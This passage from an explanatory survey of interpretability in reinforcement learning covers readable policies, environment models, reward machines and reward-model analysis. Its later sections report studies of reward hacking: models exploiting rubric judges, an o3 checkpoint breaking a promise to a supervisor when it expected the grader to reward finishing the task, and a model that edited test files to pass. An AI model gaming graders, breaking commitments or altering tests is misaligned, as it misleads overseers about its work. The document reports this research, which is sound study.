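Qian and colleagues tested with 50 participants whether people could understand the result. Participants received a decision tree and representative states from Ms. Pac-Man, and answered four questions about which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and the time taken, then asked how much they trusted the tree, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

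One question gave the values 6,187.522 for feature 2, 765.015 for feature 4 and 6,892.513 for feature 12. These values fit a tree from an earlier version of the method. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) tested that version in the same way on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. The tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, and then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. All three conditions hold, so the tree selects action 7.

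The tree that ReShap cites as the basis for the questions begins with feature 13, but none of the four questions lists a value for that feature. The tree's thresholds are also far too small for values in the thousands, so the participants probably read the earlier tree. If so, the study and the reported returns concern different policies, and the study gives no direct evidence about the trees that performed well.

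Either way, the task measures only simulatability. A participant can answer correctly without knowing that Ms. Pac-Man contains ghosts, so even 50 perfect scores would show only that people can compare numbers with thresholds and follow the branches. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but they acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning and hope to provide one with models trained on both images and text. Their study had no group that read the same tree with named features, so it cannot show how much names would have helped.

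These short trees are therefore simulatable but not decomposable, like the earlier example of a tree that tests an unexplained feature 17. They are simulatable only for someone who already has the 16 numbers. In Pong, a person can look at the screen, judge that the ball is above the paddle and apply the rule without a computer, but nobody can estimate feature 13 by looking at Ms. Pac-Man.

Names also affect what a reader can do after finding a fault. The Pong team could remove the enemy because it was an entry in a list. If feature 13 caused bad decisions, an engineer could delete it but would not know whether they had removed a misleading clue, the position of a ghost, or a mixture of the two.

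### Environment models as decision trees

An environment model has an input and an output, and both need a meaning if a person is to read its predictions. Degris, Sigaud and Wuillemin (2006), in *Learning the Structure of Factored Markov Decision Processes in Reinforcement Learning Problems*, showed how an agent can learn a readable model from experience when it already observes named variables. The model is factored, which means that it predicts each variable separately instead of predicting the whole state at once:

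P(s′|s, a) = P(x₁′|s, a) × P(x₂′|s, a) × … × P(xₙ′|s, a)

Here x₁′ to xₙ′ are the values of the n variables at the next step. For example, the state of a robot that fetches coffee might consist of six yes-or-no variables, including whether it is raining, whether the robot has an umbrella and whether the robot is wet. There are 2⁶ = 64 states, so a full table for one action would need 64 × 64 = 4,096 probabilities. A factored model needs six decision trees for each action, and each tree only has to include the variables that affect its prediction.

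The agent has to discover which variables those are. Degris and colleagues used the chi-squared test, a standard statistical test of whether two things are related. It compares the observed counts O with the counts E that one would expect if there were no relationship:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose the robot has gone outside 100 times while dry, half in rain and half in good weather. It got wet on 40 of the rainy trips and on none of the others. If rain made no difference, we would expect the robot to get wet on 20 trips and stay dry on 30 in each group. Every count differs from its expected value by 20, so χ² = 2 × (400/20 + 400/30) = 66.7. With two yes-or-no variables, chance alone produces a value above 6.63 only 1% of the time, so the tree gets a question about rain.

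Suppose the robot got wet on 21 of the 50 trips when its owner already had coffee and on 19 of the 50 when the owner had none. Then χ² is only 0.17, so the algorithm leaves the owner's coffee out of the tree. It repeats the procedure within each branch. If the robot carried an umbrella on the 10 rainy trips when it stayed dry, the next question in the rain branch will be whether the robot has an umbrella. Anyone can check the finished tree's rule that a dry robot gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella.

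The agent keeps updating its trees as it gains experience, and plans with them directly. Degris and colleagues found that this approach could improve a policy faster than methods that keep a separate entry for each state, because one branch of a tree covers many states. If the robot has learned about umbrellas while its owner had no coffee, it does not need to learn it again when the owner has some.

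The test has two weaknesses. With a 1% threshold and 100 irrelevant variables, one will pass by chance on average, so the tree may contain a meaningless question. More seriously, the test detects association, not cause. In ordinary games of Pong, the enemy's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height would pass any such test as a predictor of the ball's height. The model would consist of named variables and statistically sound questions, but its predictions would fail as soon as the enemy stopped following the ball.

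### Environment models as programs

Trees are a clumsy way to express arithmetic. The rule that a ball's next position is its current position plus its velocity takes one line of code, but a tree with a fixed prediction in each leaf would need a leaf for every combination of position and velocity. Since language models became good at programming, researchers have used them to write environment models as ordinary code. The language model receives a description of the environment, recorded transitions, or both, and writes a function that predicts the next state from a state and an action. It then revises the code where the function's predictions don't match recorded transitions.

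For Pong, part of such a program might look like this:

```
ball.y = ball.y + ball.speed_y
if ball.y < 34 or ball.y > 190:
    ball.speed_y = -ball.speed_y
```

A reader can see that the ball moves at a constant speed and reverses direction at two walls. The program is decomposable because its names and calculations have a meaning, and a few lines like these are easy to simulate. The language model is still opaque, but once it has written the program, the agent can make predictions by running the code.

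In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn the written rules and sample plays of board and card games into Python programs. The programs list the legal moves, calculate the next state and determine when the game is over, and a search algorithm uses them to look ahead. This player matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. Four of the games were new, so the language model could not have seen them in training. Half of the ten games contained hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, and for these the language model also had to write code that estimates what the player cannot see. A person reading the programs for these games has to understand both the rules and how the code makes its estimates.

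Written rules are not always available, and many environments involve chance. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that explores a hostile world, based on the survival game Crafter, with no instructions and only one attempt. Its model is a collection of small laws, each with a condition for when it applies and an effect on the next state. The model did better than a strong baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios. The format helps a reader, who can ignore every law whose condition is currently false. But the study's version of Crafter provides a structured list of objects, so the agent did not have to find them in an image.

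*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also combines many small programs, called experts. Each expert predicts some aspect of the next state. The model raises each expert's probability to a power, which serves as that expert's weight, and multiplies the results. From only a few observations, the method learned models of Pong and the difficult platform game Montezuma's Revenge that were good enough for planning and also worked in new levels.

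The combined prediction is harder to read than the individual experts. Suppose one expert gives an 80% probability that an object will move up and a 20% probability that it will move down, while another gives 30% and 70%. If their weights are 1 and 2, the combined values are 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072 for up and 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098 for down. Dividing each by their sum gives a 58% probability of moving down, but someone who had read only the first expert would have expected the object to move up. This is easy to work out with two experts, but with hundreds, a reader has to know which ones affect the same object and each one's weight.

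A person can also test a particular line of code and correct it, an advantage that a small tree shares and a neural network lacks. If the program puts a wall in the wrong place, changing one number fixes the mistake in every state. However, a program can match every recorded transition and still be wrong. If the ball never reached the upper wall in the recordings, they would not reveal that the program had left that wall out.

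### From one step to a forecast

An agent plans by applying its model repeatedly, using each prediction as the input for the next. As with a policy, a person can understand each step and still be unable to foresee the result of many steps.

Small prediction errors can accumulate over many steps. Delfosse and colleagues found that in Pong, about 60 steps pass between the start of a point and the reward for winning it. If a model underestimates the ball's vertical speed by 0.1 pixels per step, a single prediction looks almost perfect, but after 60 steps without correction, the predicted position is off by 6 pixels. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, and only the outer 3 pixels at each end produce the steep shots that usually beat the enemy. The model could therefore predict a winning shot when the ball will hit the middle of the paddle. If a model is either right or wrong at each step and its errors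 are independent, 99% accuracy gives it a 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55% chance of making 60 correct predictions in a row.

Forecasting several steps ahead is difficult even with a perfect model, because the number of relevant variables grows. Whether the coffee robot is wet after one step depends on the rain and whether it has the umbrella. Whether it has the umbrella depends on its earlier actions, which may depend on where it was. If each variable depends on two others, a forecast two steps ahead can involve four variables, and one three steps ahead can involve all six. The tree for a single step stays small, but a tree that predicted the third step directly might have to test every variable.

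A long forecast is readable when a shortcut avoids the intermediate steps. Suppose a ball starts at the lower wall, at height 34, and rises by 2 pixels per step. A person can find its height after 100 steps without calculating the 99 positions in between. The ball travels 200 pixels, which would take it to 234 if there were no upper wall at 190. That is 44 pixels past the wall, so the ball has bounced back to 190 − 44 = 146.

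The shortcut works only until the ball hits a paddle. The ball's new direction depends on which part of the paddle it hits, which in turn depends on where the agent's policy and the enemy have moved their paddles. From then on, a person has to simulate the environment model and both players together, one step at a time.

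## When can a reward function or reward model be understood?

The reward function is often the easiest part of an agent to read, because in most applications a person wrote it. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that agents do not perceive rewards in the world, so someone has to program the rewards. When a goal is too complicated to write down, such as giving a helpful answer to any question, developers instead train a reward model on people's judgements. That model is usually a neural network, which is much harder to read.

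### Rewards written as formulas and machines

Many tasks depend on the order of events. A robot that enters an office should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if it fetched the coffee first. One way to write such a task is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For example, ◇ means "now or at some later point" and □ means "always". The formula

◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) ∧ □¬broken

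requires the robot to get coffee, to reach the office afterwards, and never to break a decoration. A reader who knows the symbols can check any episode against it. However, the formula only divides episodes into successes and failures, and someone still has to turn it into rewards.

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the reward machine to express the order of events and the rewards. It has a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a rule for assigning rewards. A separate labelling function identifies which events have occurred at each step. The following table gives their machine for the coffee task. The machine starts in state u₀.

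| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | robot breaks a decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | robot gets coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | robot breaks a decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | robot reaches the office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the robot passes through the office at step 2, gets coffee at step 5 and returns to the office at step 9. The machine stays in u₀ at step 2 and moves to u₁ at step 5, with a reward of 0 both times. At step 9 the episode ends with a reward of 1. The robot enters the same office twice but receives a reward only the second time, so its policy needs the machine's state as an input as well as the robot's position.

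This machine is simulatable, because a person can work out the reward for any list of events in seconds. It is also decomposable, because every state and event has a meaning. Algorithmic transparency does not apply, since nobody trained the machine. But this assumes that the events are given, and a robot with a camera would need a neural network to detect them.

The format does not guarantee readability either. In the general version, each machine state outputs a whole reward function instead of a number, so a machine with one state can represent any reward that depends only on the current step, even one that a neural network calculates. Reward machines also cannot express rewards that require an unlimited count, such as a running total of visits to a room, because they have a finite number of states. Counting up to three visits takes four states. Toro Icarte and colleagues developed reward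 machines mainly to speed up training, and their experiments measured how well agents learned but did not measure how well people understood the rewards.

### Trees learned from human preferences

A learned reward function can also be readable. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) fits decision trees to people's comparisons of episodes. Each leaf covers a region of states and actions and gives a fixed reward for every time step the agent spends there. A small tree is therefore simulatable, and it is decomposable if its tests use quantities such as the distance to a goal.

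The algorithm first converts the comparisons into one score per episode and divides each score evenly among the time steps. It then adds questions to the tree to fit these values. Last, it removes questions that do not improve the predicted comparisons enough to justify a larger tree. Finding the best tree is computationally intractable, so the algorithm adds the best available question at each stage and may miss a better tree.

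Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four tasks with about 600 comparisons each, roughly an hour of a person's time. When the comparisons came from a known reward function, agents trained on the trees performed nearly as well as agents trained on that function. In one run, an agent had to reach food in the corner of a maze where both coordinates were at least 8. The tree gave its highest reward where the coordinates were at least 7.95 and 8.06, so anyone could see that the two regions almost matched.

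In another experiment, 62 people supplied the comparisons. The method worked for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but not for the maze or for RoboCar, a task in which a car drives to a randomly placed goal. Some of the trained cars reached the goal, while others did not approach it.

The tree showed why. It gave the highest reward within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one within 5.84, both of which made sense. Further away, it penalised the car for leaving the strip between vertical positions −1.64 and 1.68, and inside the strip it rewarded the car for facing away from the goal. The car always started in the middle of the strip, facing right, and goals on the right were easier to reach. In most successful episodes in the data, the car therefore drove straight ahead, and the algorithm wrongly treated staying in the strip as part of success.

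Dividing scores evenly can cause this. Suppose a 10-step episode scores 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The successful car spends 8 steps in the strip and 2 at the goal, while the failed car spends 2 in the strip and 8 outside it. Each step of the successful episode counts as 1 and each step of the failed one as 0. Averaging these values for each location gives the goal a reward of 1 and the strip a reward of (8 × 1 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.8. A car that stays in the strip for a whole episode then earns 8.0, almost as much as the successful car's 8.4.

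As with the Pong agent, named quantities let the researchers find a fault that poor scores alone would not have explained. However, they examined the tree after seeing the car fail, so this case does not show that they would have predicted the failure from the tree.

The moon landing task is another example of a reward that was easy to read but wrong. In one run, a single person compared episodes while the agent was learning, and the resulting tree rewarded a height near zero at any speed. The agent crashed into the ground. In a second run, the person spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training. The resulting tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the agent slowed down before landing.

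### Simplifying a learned reward

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, treated the learned reward as a black box and looked for a simpler reward function that ranks all policies in the same order. They used potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

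Here γ is the discount rate and the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over an episode, every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so they cancel. This leaves −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The policy does not affect the starting state, so the change is the same for every policy.

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor from A through B and C to a goal, where the episode ends. It earns 1 for entering the goal, and γ is 0.9. Let the potentials be 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 0 for the goal.

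| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C to the goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −2 |

Under the new reward, entering the goal from C is still better than waiting there. Entering gives −2, while waiting gives 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of −3 over an endless wait. A person who read only the last column could easily think the reward punishes reaching the goal and conclude that the agent should avoid it. The return from A was 0.81 and is now 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.19, exactly 1 less, which matches the formula.

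Jenner and Gleave reversed this process. They searched for potentials that made the rewards either as close to zero as possible on average or as steady as possible from one step to the next. In a grid world of 100 squares, this recovered a reward close to the simple original, which they had disguised with random potentials.

Simplification worked less well on rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations. In the grid world, these rewards still looked noisy afterward and were hard to understand. In the task of driving a car out of a valley, they became much simpler but kept some noise. Since the method had removed potentials cleanly when the underlying reward was correct, Jenner and Gleave concluded that the remaining noise probably reflected real errors in the learned rewards. Knowing that a reward has errors is useful before training an agent on it, even if nobody can describe them.

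The simplified reward does not generally satisfy either definition. If the learned reward is a neural network, that network remains part of the calculation, and a person reads a plot of the results. The plot is complete in a small grid world, but in the valley task it covers only selected episodes. Although the original and simplified rewards have the same best policy, that policy can be harder to find with one than with the other, so training on them may produce different agents.

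### Splitting the value into named parts

Since a Q-value combines all future rewards in one number, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed splitting it into parts, a method now known as reward decomposition. The designer writes the reward as a sum of named parts, and the agent learns a separate Q-function for each:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

Suppose the coffee robot can go left past some decorations or take a longer route to the right. Its reward has separate parts for delivering coffee, breaking things and using energy.

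| Part | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 9.0 | 8.0 | −1.0 |
| Breakage | −4.0 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Energy | −1.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |

The robot goes right because of breakage, as the last column shows. Left is better for both delivery and energy. A person who saw only the totals of 4.0 and 5.0 might have guessed that the right-hand route was shorter.

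The parts add up only if they all describe the same future behaviour. If the delivery part were calculated as if the robot would always do what was best for delivery, and the breakage part as if it would always protect the decorations, their sum would not describe any possible future.

Reward decomposition makes the Q-function's output decomposable in Lipton's sense, since each number has a meaning, but it doesn't make the Q-function simulatable, because a neural network typically calculates each part. The numbers are also predictions that can be wrong. A reader can't tell from a breakage value of −4.0 whether the robot is likely to break one expensive vase or several cheap ones, or whether it has misjudged the width of the corridor.

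### What reward models for language models prefer

The reward models that developers use to train language models take a prompt and a response and output one number. Developers commonly train them on pairs of responses that people have compared, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

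A difference of 1 between two responses' scores corresponds to a 73% probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 3 to 95%. The scores do not show whether people preferred a response for its accuracy, its tone or its length.

One way to learn what such a model favours is to test it on every possible short answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this for ten openly available reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token (a word or fragment of text) in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 answers per model.

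In the smallest model, variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" were among the highest-scoring answers. Words for violent crimes were among the lowest, but "pathologist" scored −9.25, about the same as "killers" at −9.31. Several models also gave low scores to words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals" and "Jews". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training against harmful text, in which such words often appear. The rankings differed considerably between models, even those from the same developer, and changed with the framing of the question.

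This method does not explain how a reward model calculates its scores, so it is a post-hoc analysis and meets none of the three definitions. It does cover every one-token answer to a given prompt, so none of those scores remain unknown. But that range is narrow, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens already allows 65 billion two-token answers.

### Opening up the score

Other researchers have tried to split the reward score into parts. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, combines separate scores for qualities such as honesty and safety. This is a step towards decomposability, but *SAFER* (2025) argues that such divisions stay at a high level, because the network's calculation of the honesty score is as opaque as before.

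*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model with a sparse autoencoder built into it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal values as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. The hope is that each feature will have one recognisable meaning. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of these features. If a feature for needless apologies has a value of 2 and a weight of −0.5, for instance, it lowers the score by 1. A developer can therefore change the reward by changing a weight. But people have to work out what each feature means after training, and the calculation that leads from the text to the features remains opaque.

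*reward-lens* (2026) is a set of tools for analysing existing reward models without changing them. Such a model ends by multiplying its internal values by a single list of weights, so researchers can calculate how much each component of the network added to the final score. The results show where each component is in the network, but not what it represents. Researchers have so far used the tools in tests on ArmoRM and one other model, with about 695 pairs of responses each.

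### Rubrics

Developers increasingly replace the single score with a rubric, a list of written criteria. A language model acts as judge and decides whether a response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is the criterion's weight. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets only the first and third criteria earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that the usual reward for mathematics and programming, where a computer checks the answer, is a special case with only one criterion.

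The most detailed example so far comes from Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria. Two of their requirements closely resemble decomposability. Each criterion had to describe a single behaviour, and a higher score always had to mean more of that behaviour. They therefore scored overly harsh and overly soft feedback separately.

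The experiments used 89 of the criteria, with weights fitted to a language model's rankings of responses. The weighted sum is simulatable, since a person could calculate it in under eight minutes at five seconds per multiplication, and each of its terms has a name. But the 89 scores came from the same language model that was being trained, and its scoring is neither simulatable nor decomposable.

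The criteria's names helped Gaebler and colleagues notice that the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. After they changed the weight to a penalty, the trained models' answers depended much less on users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of training. Increasing the weight on conservative arguments and reducing the weight on liberal ones also moved the models' answers in the expected direction. Raising the reward for fulfilling requests made answers both more helpful and more harmful, which one could not have told from the criterion's name alone.

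These weights still need careful reading because, as in Lipton's flu vaccine example, the weight of one criterion can depend on which related criteria are in the sum. Gaebler and colleagues also trained their models by selecting the highest-scoring response to each prompt and teaching the model to imitate it. This optimizes the reward less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because the model never searches for new ways to raise its score.

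Readable criteria can fail under that pressure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the judge used in training with a panel of three strong language models from other families. Some of the gains were false because the training judge accepted responses that did not meet the criteria. A stronger judge reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Other gains came from gaps in the rubric. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges assessing the responses as a whole preferred the model from before training. A person could understand every criterion in such a rubric and still not notice that some were missing.

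*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that models learned template-like shortcuts that satisfied the judge. Its remedy is to leave out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so a fixed template works less well. This makes the reward slightly harder to simulate, because a reader of the full rubric no longer knows which criteria counted at a given step.

### Testing whether people understand a reward

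People may not understand a reward function even if it has a readable form. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared several ways of explaining rewards. When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and found it more work to understand. Showing them the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information increased their workload. Grouping related features was the next best approach, and it reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

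Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) used two tests to measure understanding in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. In the first, people rank the features of the reward by importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons that appear in both the person's ranking and the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the true order is A, B, C and a person answers A, C, B, the rankings share two comparisons (A above B and A above C) out of four different ones, so the score is 0.5.

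In the second test, people show what they think the agent should do, for example by drawing a route. The score compares the reward of their route with the best and worst possible ones:

score = 1 − (best − person's) / (best − worst)

If the best route earns 4, the worst −6 and the person's 2, the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

In the main experiment, each square of a 5-by-5 grid had a reward between −1 and 1. Participants saw a coloured map that divided the grid into between one and eight regions. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, and others grouped them by row or column, which hid the rewards. Sanneman and colleagues measured a map's information loss as the average squared error of the best possible guess of each square's reward from the map. For example, if a region contains two squares, worth 0.8 and 0.4, the best guess for both is 0.6 and the average squared error is 0.04.

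In an analysis of 45 people, less accurate maps led to worse scores on both tests. In a grid with random rewards, the correlation between error and score was −0.83 for ranking and −0.68 for routes. In a grid where rewards fell steadily with distance from one square, the correlations were −0.97 and −0.63. Maps with more information also increased the workload, although the effect was not significant in the second grid on its own.

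In another experiment, the reward depended on the colours of samples that people had to collect. More accurate explanations again went with better rankings, but this time not with better routes. In a statistical analysis of four such measures, Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, similarly found that knowing which features matter and knowing which behaviour follows from them were separate components of understanding. These experiments used small reward functions that people could see on a map, which were probably easier to understand than a sum of 89 criteria.

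### From the reward to the behaviour

Even for the coffee machine, a person can know the reward without knowing the best behaviour. Suppose a designer tries to speed up training by adding a reward of 0.1 for getting coffee, and the robot can put the coffee down again, which returns the machine to u₀. A robot that gets coffee once and delivers it earns at most 1.1. A robot that picks the coffee up and puts it down forever earns 0.1 every second step, which is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.0 at a discount rate of 0.99. The best policy therefore never delivers the coffee.

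The table would still have only a few rows, and each would still be clear. The problem appears only when someone considers the rewards over many steps, together with the fact that the environment lets the robot put the coffee down. Potential shaping would have avoided it. If having coffee has a potential of 0.1, putting it down loses as much reward as picking it up gained, after discounting. But a designer has to suspect the problem before choosing this remedy. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that judging whether a reward is correct is as difficult as designing one.

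### From the reward to what the agent has learned

A person who knows both the reward and the best behaviour may still wrongly predict what the trained agent will do. In one example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right instead. The coin was usually on the right during training, so running there also earned the reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a similar ambiguity in language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. One model might do what its developers want, while another does what it expects the grader, the process that scores its outputs, to reward. The two models behave identically as long as the developers want the same behavior that the second model expects the grader to reward. They also earn identical rewards, so analyzing the reward function cannot distinguish them,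 however readable it is.

To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed the information the models acted on. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, numbering in the thousands. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described these preferences but not how AI models behaved, so the models could not imitate described behavior. This approach also avoids relying on a model's written reasoning, which may not mention the grader even when the grader affects the decision.

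Both copies then received a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish the task. The models were an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table below shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
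|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise when the documents said the grader valued honesty, but usually broke it when they said only the leadership did. Someone who saw only the 9% figure might have concluded that the model was honest.

The same pattern appeared in trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 programming tests, the late version followed the grader more than the early version did, while conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change. The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The method also wrongly pointed to the grader in three of four tests on a model the team had trained to please users.

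Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained it on programming tasks and rewarded it when its solutions passed a set of tests. This reward has a single criterion that is easy to understand, but the model learned to earn it by editing the test files. In one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one that cheated.

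## When is a policy simulatable?

A policy is simulatable if a person given the agent's observation can use the policy to work out the agent's action in a reasonable time. The time needed depends on the policy's form and, even more, on its size.

### A linear policy worked by hand

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* includes a complete policy for MountainCar, a standard test problem. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to swing back and forth to gain speed. The agent observes the car's position p and its velocity v, which is positive when the car moves right. The valley floor is near p = −0.5 and the goal is at 0.5. The policy calculates one score for each action and takes the action with the highest score:

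left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

no push = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The following table works out four cases.

| Position | Velocity | Left | No push | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.02 | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.60 | push right |
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 | push left |
| −0.5 | −0.005 | 0.24 | −0.64 | 0.39 | push right |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.68 | 0.44 | 0.24 | no push |

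The top two rows suggest the rule of pushing in the direction of motion, so that each push adds to the swing. But the rule is only approximate. In the third row the car is rolling slowly to the left and the policy still pushes right. At this position the policy switches to pushing left only when the velocity falls below about −0.009. In the last row the car is moving fast near the goal, and the policy lets it coast. A person who uses only the rule will therefore get some actions wrong, and needs to do the sums to get them all right.

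Each action takes 14 operations: six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons. At five seconds per operation, that is a little over a minute. The usual standard for solving MountainCar is to reach the goal in 110 steps on average. An episode of that length takes 1,540 operations, or just over two hours, even if a computer supplies the position and velocity at every step.

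A shorter calculation doesn't always make a policy better. Qian and colleagues also fitted policies that use a single formula and round its output to get an action number. In one Ms. Pac-Man state the formula gives 6.76, so the agent takes action 7. This is less work than calculating a score for each of the nine actions. However, the numbers are only labels, so action 7 is not a compromise between actions 6 and 8. In RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, these policies earned almost no reward.

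Linear policies also get long quickly, because a policy with n inputs and m outputs has n × m weights. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies for robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The policy for the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with 17 inputs and 6 motor commands, has 102 weights, and a person could do the multiplications for one step in under nine minutes. The humanoid has 376 inputs and 17 motor commands, so its policy has 6,392 weights, and one step would take almost nine hours.

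The humanoid policies earned average rewards of over 11,500, the highest reported at the time. So a linear policy can perform very well and still be far beyond what a person can simulate. The movement is also not obvious from the weights. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training with 100 random seeds, some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that success on these tasks came more from exploiting the simulator's approximations than from learning to walk sensibly. The results are therefore weak evidence that linear policies would be enough for real robots.

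### Trees, formulas and programs

A person following a decision tree makes one comparison at each level and does no arithmetic. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, produced a tree for Atari Pong with 769 nodes, of which 384 are questions and 385 are leaves. No path has more than 16 questions, so a person can find one action in a minute or so. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that such deep trees are not simulatable, because people cannot do the computations. This seems too strict for a single action, which takes at most 16 comparisons, but it is more convincing for the whole tree, because nobody could keep all 384 questions in mind and know how the agent plays.

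Lipton suggested two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. They can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. Bastani and colleagues produced a decision tree for the half-cheetah with 9,757 nodes. If the tree is well balanced, choosing an action takes about 13 comparisons, which is much less work than the linear policy's 102 multiplications. But to read the entire policy, a person would have to go through 4,878 questions in the tree and only 102 weights in the linear policy.

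Another form divides the states into regions and uses a short formula in each. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, give a policy with three regions for a version of MountainCar in which the action is a force between −1 (full force left) and 1 (full force right). Each region has a reference point, and the agent uses the formula that belongs to the nearest one. Around the valley floor the formula is

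force = −1.846p + 39.945v − 1.567

At position −0.5, a velocity of 0.02 gives a force of 0.15 to the right. A velocity of −0.02 gives −1.44, which the environment limits to −1. On the right-hand slope, the policy applies full force to the right. This is easy to follow and makes policies easy to compare. From a standstill at −0.5, this policy pushes left with a force of 0.64, while the three-score policy pushes right.

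Finding the nearest reference point is trivial with three points and two inputs. For BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot with 24 inputs, the method needed about 117 regions. A person would have to do about 8,300 operations to compare one state with every reference point before knowing which formula to use. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any insight.

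A program can combine conditions, formulas and past observations. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. Their program for the accelerator uses only two of the 29 available sensors, the car's distance from the centre line and the engine speed (rpm), on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewritten in plainer notation, it is:

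```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
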